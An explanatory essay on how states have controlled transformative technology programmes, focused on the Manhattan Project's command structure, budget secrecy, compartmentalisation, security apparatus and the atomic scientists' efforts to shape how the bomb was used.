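# Historical precedents for state control of transformative technology programmes

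## How a state can control a technical programme

Governments have several times taken charge of a technology that they expected to decide wars or reorder politics. They usually did so through a programme, which is a large, state-funded effort to build something specific, with its own leadership, sites and budget. The best known is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs for the United States during the Second World War. Others are the Soviet atomic project, the German rocket programme, Apollo and Pakistan's bomb. People who write about artificial intelligence now look to all of them for precedents.

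The cases below include successes and failures, democracies and dictatorships, wartime and peacetime programmes, and secret and open work. Most are famous and well documented, so they are not a random sample, and we can't infer much from them about how common each outcome is in general.

### Directing people who know more

A ruler who wants an atomic bomb or a moon rocket can seldom judge the science, and so has to direct people who can. Social scientists call this a principal-agent problem, in which a superior (the principal) has difficulty controlling a subordinate (the agent) who knows more and may want something else. Guston (2000), in *Between Politics and Science*, applies the idea to research, with the government as principal and the scientists as agent. He starts from the geologist John Wesley Powell's 1884 testimony to a commission of the US Congress. Powell argued that researchers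 constantly have to modify their work, and that lawmakers therefore could not "directly restrict or control these operations by law". Guston accepts that researchers have to do this, but thinks it a poor excuse for leaving them alone.

Suppose a defence minister wants a device that can find submarines from the air. One laboratory promises it in two years, and another says it will take five and may never work. The minister cannot tell whether the first director is more capable or just more willing to make promises, so he may well choose the wrong one. Economists call this problem adverse selection. He picks the first. Eighteen months later the director reports that the detector "performs well under test conditions". That could mean that it nearly works, that it works only in a small tank, or that half the money has gone into a question about magnetism that the director finds more interesting.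 Because the minister cannot tell which is true, the director has the chance to shirk or divert money, a problem called moral hazard. A second expert could check the report, but the minister would have the same difficulty choosing that expert.

In an interview published by the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, the army officer in charge of the Manhattan Project, recalled a period when his engineers could not make the barrier, a vital component of one of the uranium plants. He saw no reason to tell his superior that things were going badly. He added that nobody in that position should have let him go "freewheeling" as he did.

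The remedies Guston lists for principals are monitoring, rewards that give the agent a share in the result, and competition between agencies. The idea of competition comes from the economist William Niskanen, who modelled a government bureau as the only supplier to a committee that is its only patron. With no market price, the committee pays for a bigger bureau than it would want if it knew the true costs. A rival bureau gives the committee a basis for comparison. Other scholars reply that Congress already has enough tools to control the bureaucracy, including budgets, new laws, confirmation of appointments and oversight. Guston doesn't take a side. For very large programmes, competition has the drawback that few states can pay for two.

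The problem also recurs at each level of delegation, from voters to representatives, from representatives to agencies, and from agencies to contractors. A dictator doesn't answer to voters but still relies on ministers, who rely on managers, who rely on scientists, and any of them can fail to pass bad news up.

### The instruments of control

The most direct way to control a programme is through the chain of command, by appointing its head, giving him orders and dismissing him if necessary. A state can also stop almost any large project by cutting off its funds, but a budget gives it less control over the project's direction, because it determines how much work the scientists do but not what they work on. Owning sites and materials gives more precise control. If the state owns the only uranium plant, a physicist who quarrels with the state can take his ideas elsewhere but can't test them.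 This works only where the technology depends on scarce resources.

Compartmentalisation is the rule that each worker learns only what his or her own task requires. *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a report by the National Counterintelligence Center, quotes wartime regulations that allowed a person to have information only if the job required it, and only as much as the job required. Employees were to work in small teams and could neither inspect nor discuss what other teams were doing. The purpose was to keep secrets from foreign powers, but the rule also affects who holds power inside a programme. Each scientist still knows more than the manager about his own piece, but only the people at the top know how the pieces fit together. That gives a manager an advantage over his staff, and quite possibly over the politicians he answers to. The drawback is that two researchers who each hold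 half of an answer may never meet.

A state can control specialists by refusing or withdrawing security clearance, the official permission to see secret information. Specialists whose whole field is secret lose their careers if they lose clearance. The threat is weaker when the state needs the person. Army investigators doubted the loyalty of J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the bomb laboratory, but Groves cleared him in July 1943 as "absolutely essential to the project".

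Laws can bind people who do not work for the programme. Since 1946, for example, US law has treated information on nuclear weapons as Restricted Data, which is secret unless the government declassifies it, no matter who produced it. Surveillance extends monitoring beyond the workplace. The officer who investigated Oppenheimer, for instance, proposed giving him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Coercion, meaning the threat of prison or worse, is easy for a ruler to use where courts are weak. But it probably makes the knowledge problem harder, because a frightened engineer has reason to hide a failed test.

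Civilian oversight is supervision by elected or appointed officials who stand outside both the armed forces and the programme. Their authority does not depend on superior expertise. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* quotes the political scientist Peter Feaver as saying that in democratic theory, "even when civilians are less expert, they are still rightfully in charge". In practice, Feaver argues in *Armed servants* (2003), soldiers obey according to how likely they think civilians are to catch and punish misbehaviour. If that holds for laboratories too, strict compartmentalisation undermines oversight, because officials without access to the secret work can't detect misbehaviour in it.

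### Running the work, deciding its use, ruling the state

Control of a programme can mean any of three powers. Running the work is the power to hire, spend, set the schedule and choose between designs. Authority over use is the recognised right to decide whether and how to use the finished technology. Ruling the state covers everything else a government decides, from war and peace to who holds office next.

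One person can control both a programme and the use of what it produces without governing the country, as Groves did during the Manhattan Project. He ran the project and also wrote the July 1945 order for the atomic strikes on Japan, which the Secretary of War approved. Groves later described President Truman's part as "one of noninterference". On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Groves received word that he was not to release another bomb over Japan without the president's express authority. The President and the Bomb's *Presidential unilateral nuclear use authority under Truman* treats that message as a more convincing origin of presidential control than the decision to bomb Hiroshima. Groves continued to run the project.

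Authority over use belongs to whoever can give a valid order. *The President and the Bomb* defines the American system as one in which every lawful order to use a nuclear weapon must trace back to the president, and nobody else has a formal veto. The president may consult others or delegate the power in advance. A state could instead have a committee give the order (the Soviet Politburo is the usual example) or require two officials to agree. Such authority can exist without a statute. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) attributes the president's sole authority largely to policy tradition, which the Defense Department reaffirmed in a 2024 report to Congress.

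Custody is physical possession of finished weapons, as distinct from the authority to order their use. US law separates the two. Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* (2020) cites a provision that lets the president direct civilian agencies to deliver weapons into the Defense Department's custody, for whatever use he thinks necessary. While a civilian commission held the bombs in the late 1940s, the armed forces could not have used one without permission. By January 1961 they held about 90 per cent of the stockpile. The president's formal authority was unchanged, but preventing unauthorised use now depended on the forces obeying it, rather than on locked storehouses. Some commanders also had advance approval to use the weapons in certain emergencies.

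### Political capture and faction takeover

Political capture occurs when a programme's scientists, managers or military guardians gain power over state decisions beyond the programme. The term comes from the study of regulation, where people use "capture" loosely. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, one columnist argued that regulation had obviously failed and that the regulator was a striking example of capture. Carpenter and Moss, who quote him, accept that such charges may be right, but they define capture more strictly. Their definition, as quoted in the New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, requires that regulation be turned away from the public interest "consistently or repeatedly" and "by the intent and action of the industry itself".

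That standard is demanding when applied to technical programmes. It requires a decision outside the programme, such as a treaty, a war, a succession or another ministry's budget, and some sign that the ruler or the lawful body would otherwise have decided differently. The record should also show that the programme's people used their hold on the technology to get their way, preferably more than once, for instance by threatening to withhold it. A big budget, fame, and advice that a ruler followed because he already agreed with it do not qualify. A weapons scientist who later becomes a minister is a harder case, which depends on whether the programme put him in office.

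Even with a definition, capture is hard to demonstrate. One needs a benchmark for what the state would have wanted, and Carpenter, in ProMarket, suggests the public interest as set out in enacted law. That works much better for the United States than for a dictatorship, where the ruler's own recorded orders may be the nearest substitute. *Civilian Control of the Military* also points out that few issues clearly set civilians against officers, and that mixed coalitions often fight one another. Moss and Carpenter insist in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that capture is a matter of degree, so a programme might dominate arms policy and nothing else.

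Military guardians need separate treatment because they have their own weapons. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, describes the field's central concern as how to have armed forces strong enough to protect a state and obedient enough not to threaten it. McMahon and Slantchev (2015), in *The Guardianship Dilemma*, cite counts of 260 coups between 1919 and 2004, nearly 9 per cent of leadership changes in that period.

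Their own contribution is a model of when a general rebels. He gets a benefit $b$, somewhere between 0 and 1, from the existing order. Ruling in person would be worth 1, defeat is worth 0, and attempting a coup costs him $c$. He would beat the ruler's defences with probability $p_R$. Whether he rebels or not, he must then face the state's other enemies, whom he beats with probability $p_T$. Loyalty is therefore worth $p_T b$ and a coup $p_R p_T - c$, so he rebels only if

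$$p_T(p_R - b) > c.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that $b = 0.4$, $c = 0.1$ and $p_R = 0.7$. With no outside enemy, $p_T$ is 1, the left side is 0.3, and the general rebels. If an enemy is so strong that $p_T$ falls to 0.3, the left side is 0.09 and he stays loyal, because there is little point in seizing a state that is likely to lose a war. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that an army becomes dangerous to its ruler when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler does, and that a serious threat alone is not enough. A ruler who overestimates the enemy will pay for a strong army, which a better-informed general can then use against him.

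This is the same principal-agent problem, except that the agent has troops. A laboratory director has private knowledge but no troops, so his $p_R$ in the model is close to zero unless he allies himself with someone who has them. That is a reason to examine who guards a programme as closely as who runs it.

In a faction takeover, the reverse of capture, one part of the regime seizes the programme from its managers. The evidence is easier to find because it appears in appointments, signatures, budgets and sometimes arrests. A new body would probably start appointing the managers and issuing the orders, for its own purposes and against the will of the people it displaced. An agreed transfer is not a takeover. In 1942, for example, the leaders of the American atomic effort chose to hand its administration to the army, largely because they thought the army could best keep it secret. A takeover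 can leave the ruler as strong as before if the factions are fighting beneath him. It can also turn into capture later if the winning faction uses the programme to gain power elsewhere.

### Why an atomic bomb needed physicists and factories

Several of the cases involve nuclear weapons, which work by fission. A neutron, one of the particles found in an atom's nucleus, or core, strikes the nucleus of a heavy atom such as uranium and splits it in two. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, explains that this releases energy and usually two more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If every fission sets off two others, about seventy rounds are enough to split more than 10<sup>20</sup> nuclei. But uranium-235, the form suited to a bomb, makes up only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so vast plants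 have to separate the two by a tiny difference in weight. Alternatively, a reactor can turn uranium-238 into plutonium. Chemists can extract plutonium far more easily, but a plutonium bomb is much harder to make. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, estimates that Oak Ridge, the Tennessee site that separated the uranium, took about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and that all the scientific work cost 8 per cent.

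Scientists were cheap but hard to replace. Goldberg (1995) writes in *Groves and the Scientists* that Groves saw their contribution as crucial, but as only one of many critical components. A state at war could order more concrete and hire more labourers, but the supply of first-rate physicists was more or less fixed. Their mistakes were also hard for anyone else to spot. Ord reports that German scientists measured the properties of graphite wrongly and ruled it out as a reactor material, which left them dependent on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. The scientists never found the error, and government ministers could not have found it for them.

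## The Manhattan Project: command, money and secrecy

The US government began looking into uranium in October 1939 but did not put one person in charge of building a bomb until September 1942. During those three years, control passed from a small advisory committee to a civilian research agency and then to the Army. Ord puts the government's spending in that period at about $15 million, less than a hundredth of what it spent in the next three years.

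### From the Uranium Committee to the Army

President Franklin Roosevelt set up the Advisory Committee on Uranium after Albert Einstein and the physicist Leo Szilard wrote to him about the military possibilities of fission. According to the American Institute of Physics' *The Manhattan Project and predecessor organizations*, its first members were a civilian chairman, Lyman Briggs, and one officer each from the Army and the Navy. They were to follow the research and advise the government, but they could not give orders to the universities doing the research.

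In June 1940 Roosevelt created the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), chaired by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush belonged to a small circle of people who ran American science, and the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II* mentions his earlier conversations with the presidents of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The NDRC absorbed the uranium committee and, as a civilian organisation, dropped the committee's two military officers. A year later Roosevelt placed the NDRC inside a new Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), directed by Bush, and James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, took over the NDRC. Bush could now give orders to Conant, and Conant to Briggs, but they controlled the physicists mostly through the contracts that paid for the research.

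Important information could still fail to reach senior officials. In 1941 British scientists sent the United States the MAUD report, which argued that a uranium bomb was feasible, and Briggs filed it without showing it to the American scientists. Ord recounts that Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, head of the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, about the report, and the two of them pressed its case in Washington.

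Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace on 9 October 1941. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, Roosevelt told him to move as fast as he could and to explore construction with the Army, but not to go beyond research and development without further permission. Broad policy became the responsibility of a Top Policy Group made up of Bush, Conant, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall. But Roosevelt kept control of international relations himself and left Bush to deal only with technical liaison, according to the physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*.

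Below the Top Policy Group, Bush appointed Lawrence, Harold Urey and Arthur Compton to run research on the rival ways of making bomb material, and put Eger Murphree, a chemical engineer from Standard Oil, in charge of the engineering studies. Bush made the final decisions on recommendations for construction contracts. His written authority was slight. In January 1942 Roosevelt returned Bush's report with a handwritten "OK" and advised Bush to keep it in his own safe. The Department of Energy concludes that no single decision created the project, and that Roosevelt's formal approval in December 1942 was almost inevitable after so many smaller ones. So probably no one ever weighed the whole programme, at its eventual cost, and decided to go ahead.

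Bush had long expected the Army to build the factories, because it had construction experience and seemed best placed to keep the secret. In mid-1942 he transferred process development, materials, engineering design and the choice of sites to the Army Corps of Engineers, along with about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget. The OSRD's uranium section, S-1, kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. Gosling sees this as the point when research scientists stopped dominating the effort and began to support a construction enterprise. By December the Army was ready to take over the rest.

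### Groves and the Military Policy Committee

The Army's first commander of the project, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious, and the purchase of a site in Tennessee stalled. Bush wanted a committee to supervise the military side and assumed that it would choose a new officer to run the work, but the Army chose first. It picked Colonel Leslie Groves, the deputy chief of Army construction. According to the Y-12 National Security Complex's *Final decisions that led to Y-12*, Groves called on Bush on 17 September 1942 and announced that he was in charge. Bush was alarmed enough to seek assurances about him from the Under Secretary of War and two generals. Within two days Groves had moved to acquire the Tennessee site.

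On 23 September, Stimson formed the Military Policy Committee that Bush had wanted, with Bush as chairman, Conant as his alternate, and one member each from the Navy and the Army. Stimson first named Groves as the Army member but replaced him later that day with Major General Wilhelm Styer. Groves was pleased because he thought Styer could do more for him there.

According to Gosling, Bush hoped to give scientists better access to decisions than they had while the Army and S-1 worked in parallel. The committee had wide formal powers. Bush (1942), in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, described it as having general charge of developing and manufacturing the bombs and of "the plans for their use as a weapon". Groves had executive charge and was to work closely with Conant. The Department of Energy compares the committee to a corporate board of directors,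 with Groves answering to it.

Very few people had this access. In February 1943 Conant and the physicist Richard Tolman formally became Groves's scientific advisers. They replaced S-1's executive committee, whose members included Lawrence, Urey and Compton, as his main link with the OSRD. From then on a physicist who disagreed with Groves had to persuade a laboratory director or reach Conant, Tolman or Bush. The Military Policy Committee was already discussing the use of the weapon. Arjun Makhijani traces what seems to be the first conversation about a target to its meeting of 5 May 1943, more than two years before the first test.

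On paper, orders now went from Roosevelt and the Top Policy Group to the Military Policy Committee, then to Groves, and through his district engineer to the contractors and laboratories. Groves also prepared the committee's briefings, which gave him considerable influence over what his superiors knew.

### Contracts and priorities

Most people who worked on the bomb worked for contractors, not the government. The OSRD had already contracted with universities for research, and those contracts required scientists to sign over their inventions in the field to the United States. The Army hired industrial firms as well. Groves doubted that his main contractor, Stone and Webster, could also handle the plutonium work, so he turned to the chemical company DuPont, which agreed in October 1942 to build a plutonium separation plant.

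The project carried risks that ordinary construction did not. Bush told the Top Policy Group that there was a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area. Workers or neighbours might also sue many years later over injuries that a company could not disprove. Bush therefore asked Roosevelt to allow contracts under which the government paid for all the work and covered the contractor against any loss, including the cost of lawsuits. These terms gave contractors little financial reason to keep costs down. But the government needed companies with experience of running large chemical plants, and the terms made it easier for those companies to take the work.

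In the war economy, factories filled orders according to priority ratings, so a project with enough money but a low rating could still be unable to get steel or motors. Groves obtained a top rating, AAA, within days of his appointment. According to a summary of his memoir in *Book Summaries*, Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, gave way when Groves threatened to go to the president. That December, Bush warned that without the highest priorities nobody could predict when bombs would be ready, and that the delays might make the project not worth continuing as a wartime effort.

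With money and priorities assured, Groves could pay for several rival methods at once. This gave him some of the competition that Guston recommends to principals, without a second programme. In November 1942 a committee of industrial engineers reviewed the options and favoured a $150 million plant to separate uranium by gaseous diffusion, which means pumping it as a gas through thousands of porous barriers. The committee also wanted reactors for plutonium, at $100 million. It thought little of Lawrence's electromagnetic method, which at its existing capacity would have needed at least 22,000 units to produce a kilogram a day. For that method it recommended only a $10 million plant to produce test quantities. Conant's support helped to keep the method in the programme. The electromagnetic plant eventually cost $478 million, nearly as much as the diffusion plant, according to Brookings' *The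 Costs of the Manhattan Project*.

### What the programme cost

In December 1942 Bush estimated that the whole programme would cost $400 million, but added that the true figure was impossible to estimate even approximately. Ord calculates that the government had spent $1.83 billion by the end of August 1945, including $76 million for the bombers and the training of their crews. Spending peaked in 1944 at about 0.4 per cent of US GDP. The whole effort cost about 0.75 per cent of one year's GDP, or nine days of American war spending. Higher totals, such as the common figure of $2.2 billion, include spending up to the end of 1946.

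*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) finds that nearly three-quarters of the money went on plant rather than operations. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4 per cent. This fits Oppenheimer's testimony to Congress in 1945. He deplored his colleagues' tendency to pretend that they had done the job with their own hands, and said that scientists had been essential to making the bomb but could not have made it alone.

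Contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, almost one in every thousand people in the country. Wellerstein (2013) estimates in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* that about half a million people had worked on the bomb by the end of the war. He assumes that about 17 per cent of the workforce had to be replaced each month, a rate he chose to fit the hiring records. Monthly turnover among construction workers at Hanford, the plutonium site in Washington state, averaged 20 per cent, with three resignations for every dismissal. Several hundred thousand people therefore left the project while it was still secret, but most of them did not know what they were building, which made their leaving much less dangerous.

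### Hiding the money from Congress

*We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) quotes Bush as telling Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy". The early money came instead from discretionary funds Roosevelt controlled. Later the Army drew on a general engineering budget, and by December 1942 the Chief of Engineers had supplied $85 million from his construction funds. Bush also asked permission to sign contracts worth more than the money in hand, which would commit the government before Congress had voted the rest.

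This worked until the sums grew too large. In early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the coming fiscal year, and Roosevelt agreed that a few members of Congress would have to know. On 18 February Stimson, Bush and General Marshall briefed three House leaders, including Speaker Sam Rayburn, on what the bomb was, what it might do and how much it had cost. The three leaders promised to get the money through committee without revealing its purpose. Four senators received the same briefing in June. All seven supported the project, and for the rest of the year they kept it from most of their colleagues.

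Members who asked questions on their own had less success. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating war production, was the best known of those whom officials turned away. Another was Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the House Appropriations Committee, who said in February 1945 that he had heard rumours of waste and wanted to see the sites before he approved more money. Stimson and a fellow congressman persuaded him not to object on the House floor by promising him a visit to some of the installations. In May, according to the National Counterintelligence Center, he and four colleagues spent two days at the Tennessee site and came back convinced that the government had spent the money well. The visit provided some oversight, but Groves himself guided it, and the five congressmen could hardly have judged a diffusion plant for themselves.

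Groves insisted that nobody should have access merely because of his rank or office, and this rule applied even to the vice president. Wallace had known about the bomb from the start because Roosevelt included him. Truman succeeded Wallace in January 1945, but nobody explained the programme to him until Roosevelt died in April. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945), dated 23 April, explained the project from the beginning, starting with the weapon's purpose. Stimson briefed Truman two days later.

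Historians disagree about these arrangements. Gosling calls secrecy a "blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. For example, Groves skipped the pilot-plant stage and fixed factory designs before the research was finished. Wellerstein objects that the same secrecy concealed a fivefold cost overrun. In an ordinary programme, Groves would have had to explain each increase to people who could refuse it, but here hardly anyone could. The overrun doesn't prove waste, since the technology was new and Bush had warned that his estimate was unreliable.

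### Compartmentalisation at work

Scientists began the secrecy themselves. In 1939 refugee physicists tried to persuade their American colleagues to stop publishing on fission, and from April 1940 a committee of the National Research Council got most of them to hold back sensitive papers. Szilard was the leading campaigner, though he later became one of the fiercest critics of the Army's rules. The NDRC adopted compartmentalisation two years before the Army took over. In *Groves interview Fred Freed* (1963), Groves also said that the scientists had established the policy first, and that he had meant almost from the start to keep the secret from the Soviet Union as well as from Germany and Japan.

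The Army extended the rule from research to nearly everything else. Officials divided factory blueprints so that no recipient could tell what the whole plant was for. Suppliers could not make and assemble a piece of equipment in the same place, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several sellers. Workers at the electromagnetic plant received a plausible but false account of what they were making. Censors read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines, and in June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or certain elements, including uranium and plutonium.

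Laboratories needed written agreements to share results. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Compton, who ran the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, agreed on what information could pass between Chicago and Los Alamos. They allowed only information that would benefit the work at both places, and named the people who could exchange it. They excluded information about production reactors, weapons and timetables. If a question was especially sensitive, Oppenheimer or one designated group leader had to travel to Chicago to discuss it.

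American officials also used the rule to limit what they shared with Britain. In December 1942 Bush recommended giving the British only information that they could use in the current war. Under his proposal, the British could still exchange information freely with the American firms building the diffusion plant, because they were developing their own diffusion process. They would not see the designs of the plutonium and heavy-water plants, or any work from the bomb laboratory. The British came to regard compartmentalisation as an excuse for withholding information, and the two governments negotiated for many months before settling the dispute.

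### The Los Alamos exception

Groves originally planned Los Alamos as a military laboratory with scientists serving as commissioned officers. Oppenheimer accepted the idea, but the people he wanted to hire did not. Isidor Rabi and Robert Bacher, physicists working on radar at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought a military chain of command was a bad way to make scientific decisions. Oppenheimer asked Conant and Groves for help, and they wrote a letter setting out a compromise. As Gosling describes it, the laboratory would remain civilian through 1943, with Oppenheimer in charge of all scientific work and the Army in charge of the post and its security. Conant and Groves expected to militarise the laboratory for the final stages but never did.

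Bacher joined and led the experimental physics division. Groves had probably given way because he could not replace such people. He could have ordered an officer to New Mexico, but Rabi and Bacher were civilians who already had important war work and could stay where they were.

The scientists' civilian status left open how much they could tell one another. Edward Condon, a Westinghouse physicist and Oppenheimer's deputy, believed the security rules would cut the laboratory off from the work it depended on. He resigned on 26 April 1943, after about a month, and told Oppenheimer that the policy meant doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back". Oppenheimer never found a proper replacement. Seidel's *Here's your damned organization chart* quotes David Hawkins, who joined the laboratory as an administrator, as conceding that leaving so much administration to scientists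 made the place more united but less efficient.

The following month, Oppenheimer got round part of the problem by starting a weekly colloquium, suggested by the physicist Hans Bethe, where staff members heard about work across the laboratory. Groves called it a major security hazard. Oppenheimer replied that people who understood the project would better understand the need for secrecy. Groves allowed the meetings for the sake of morale, but prohibited any discussion of other laboratories or production schedules.

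### Groves's own intelligence service

An Army engineer district normally handled routine local security and asked military intelligence for help with anything larger. Groves built a more independent security organisation. John Lansdale, a lawyer turned intelligence officer, visited the Army's regional commands in the United States and asked each to choose one officer who would report directly to him, bypassing the local intelligence chief and the commanding general. Lansdale's group sat in the intelligence offices at the Pentagon, but in practice it answered to Groves.

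At the end of 1943 the Army planned to hand domestic counterintelligence to the regional commands. Groves feared losing control of the files and investigations. When Lansdale failed to get an exemption, Groves moved the whole unit into the Manhattan Project and brought Lansdale into his own office. The project eventually had eleven branch intelligence offices across the country.

The project's security agents worked undercover in offices, laboratories and plants, and set up listening posts. Surveillance squads posed as hotel clerks, painters, tourists or gamblers to follow suspects, and carried hidden recorders and cameras with special lenses. Bodyguards, who also served as drivers, accompanied Oppenheimer, Lawrence, Compton and the physicist Enrico Fermi almost continuously. Officials censored the mail at Los Alamos.

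A security investigation could end a career without a trial. In August 1943 Oppenheimer told Army investigators that a friend had acted as a go-between for people passing information from Berkeley to the Soviet Union, but he refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. The University of California soon dismissed the friend, Haakon Chevalier, who taught French literature there. The National Counterintelligence Center now considers it unlikely that Chevalier passed on any secrets. The Radiation Laboratory also dismissed employees whom investigators identified as suspects, and the Army drafted those it could, to watch them in harmless postings.

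Groves used his private intelligence service to protect the programme, and its recorded targets were project employees and people in contact with them. Such a service could make a programme director dangerous to the politicians above him, but the known cases do not show Groves using his to influence appointments or policy elsewhere.

### Soviet spies and the limits of secrecy

Secrecy held best against the American public, though some details leaked. In late 1943 a columnist in the *Washington Post* wrote that Truman's committee was about to investigate a half-billion-dollar project in Washington state. Newspapers in Tennessee printed an official's remark that the state's Clinton works were secretly producing a weapon that might end the war. The Office of Censorship had both stories withdrawn before they spread widely. Many of the project's own workers learned its purpose from the radio after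 Hiroshima.

The Army found no German or Japanese espionage against the project. Wellerstein attributes this largely to the weakness of Axis intelligence in the United States, which missed several prominent leaks, rather than to the project's security. Soviet intelligence was a more serious threat, and its agents were obtaining information from Berkeley by early 1943 and from Chicago by early 1944. Investigators broke up both groups, but the Chicago contacts had already delivered considerable technical information.

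No one caught the spies at Los Alamos during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist, arrived there in 1944 as a member of the British team. The National Counterintelligence Center dates his first delivery to June 1945, but Fuchs had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union since 1941, while working on the British programme. Theodore Hall, a 19-year-old American physicist, approached Soviet contacts in late 1944. Both knew about implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze plutonium, which the second type of bomb depended on. British authorities arrested Fuchs in 1950, and the United States never prosecuted Hall. David Greenglass, an Army sergeant at the laboratory, also supplied information. Soviet physicists could therefore learn about the design from several people, while only a handful of members of Congress knew that it existed.

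The worst leaks came from the laboratory with the most open discussion, and stricter rules, including on the colloquium, might have reduced what Fuchs learned. But he and Hall both worked on implosion, so each needed to know a good deal about it to do his job. Compartmentalisation limits what a spy can learn outside his own work, but it offers little protection if that work is itself the important secret. The state then has to rely on security clearance, and both men had been cleared.

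### Did compartmentalisation slow the work?

Groves called compartmentalisation "the very heart of security" and thought it also made people work better, by keeping scientists to their own tasks and reminding them that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy their curiosity. This view has some merit, because the programme had a deadline and physicists who are free to follow any interesting question may not finish a bomb.

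Szilard made the strongest claim on the other side. He told a congressional committee after the war that compartmentalisation had stopped scientists from realising that they could make enough uranium-235 for bombs, and that without it "we could have had it eighteen months earlier". Groves can't have been mainly responsible for that delay, because a committee under Compton had already concluded by November 1941, ten months before he took charge, that separating enough uranium was feasible. If secrecy delayed that conclusion, it was the civilian NDRC's secrecy, and a chairman who had filed away the British report was at least as much to blame.

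More moderate critics are harder to dismiss because several of them held senior positions. Compton suggested exempting more people from the restrictions in December 1942. Tolman, Groves's adviser, worried in June 1943 that the rules for exchanges between Chicago and Los Alamos might prove too strict, and Oppenheimer found the links inadequate soon afterwards. One late discovery may illustrate how the restrictions slowed progress. Ord notes that the Americans realised only towards the end of the war that their separation methods worked best at different stages of enrichment, and that running them in series greatly improved efficiency. He does not blame compartmentalisation for the delay, but people are slow to make such connections when each group knows only its own method.

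Nobody can say how long the work would have taken under looser rules. Groves considered speed more important than secrecy, so he cleared people whom security officers distrusted, including Oppenheimer. James Franck, a physicist at the Chicago laboratory, said in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy out of necessity, but that the "stiff price" was wasted talent and lost time.

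The rules also determined who could discuss what the bomb was for. Wellerstein counts fewer than a dozen people who had a say in wartime policy on the bomb. Most scientists were not among them, and some Chicago scientists who tried to reopen the question of using it in 1945 had to do so from outside that group.

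## The atomic scientists' attempts to influence how the bomb was used

Between 1939 and August 1945, several physicists tried to influence what governments did with atomic weapons. The most persistent was Leo Szilard, a Hungarian who had left Berlin when the Nazis took power and spent the war at the Chicago laboratory. His early efforts had some success because they concerned publication, which scientists still controlled.

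### Secrecy and the Einstein letter

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, and kept quiet because he saw that it might lead to a bomb. According to Ord, Szilard patented the idea and in 1936 gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, but this had almost no effect on later events. When news of fission came out in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish work on chain reactions. Joliot-Curie's team refused. Its second article in *Nature*, on 22 April, showed that fission released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction, and a week later German officials held a secret meeting on the subject.

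Szilard had more success keeping particular results unpublished. Fermi agreed to withhold his measurements of graphite, which German scientists wrongly ruled out. In May 1940 the physicist Louis Turner asked Szilard whether to publish a paper on how to make what is now called plutonium, and Turner agreed to delay it. Ord thinks the paper would have moved other countries towards a plutonium bomb. He is less sure that withholding the graphite measurements mattered, because Soviet physicists published accurate figures and the Germans apparently didn't notice.

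Szilard needed money from the government, so he drafted a letter to Roosevelt, which Einstein signed on 2 August 1939. *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (Einstein, 1939) warned that uranium might make a new kind of bomb possible and that Germany might be working on one, and it asked for funds to speed up American research. According to Palladium's *Leo Szilard’s Failed Quest to Build a Ruling Class*, Alexander Sachs, a friend of the president, took the letter to the White House that autumn. Szilard had added a note proposing a liaison between the administration and the physicists, and he implied that he should have the job. Roosevelt instead gave the matter to Lyman Briggs's committee, which authorised $6,000 for research and took months to pay it.

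Two years later Roosevelt excluded the scientists from policy. In October 1941 Vannevar Bush brought him the British findings and mentioned that British scientists advised on how to use the weapon. Ord writes that Roosevelt chose not to copy this practice, and that Bush then told the American scientists not to discuss or suggest policy. Bush's diaries show that he partly wanted to silence Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton. In 1945 officials asked both men for advice on how to use the bomb.

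### Bohr's meetings with Roosevelt and Churchill

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist second only to Einstein in fame, had escaped from occupied Denmark and joined the Allied work. He wanted the United States and Britain to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, so that the powers could agree on international control before an arms race began. In a July 1944 memorandum to Roosevelt, which he reprinted in his 1950 *Open Letter to the United Nations*, Bohr warned that without such an agreement any temporary advantage might be outweighed by "a perpetual menace to human security". He thought a country could test the others' sincerity only by asking what concessions they would make. But he conceded, in a passage quoted in *The atomic bomb* (2017), that "the responsible statesmen alone can have insight as to the actual political possibilities".

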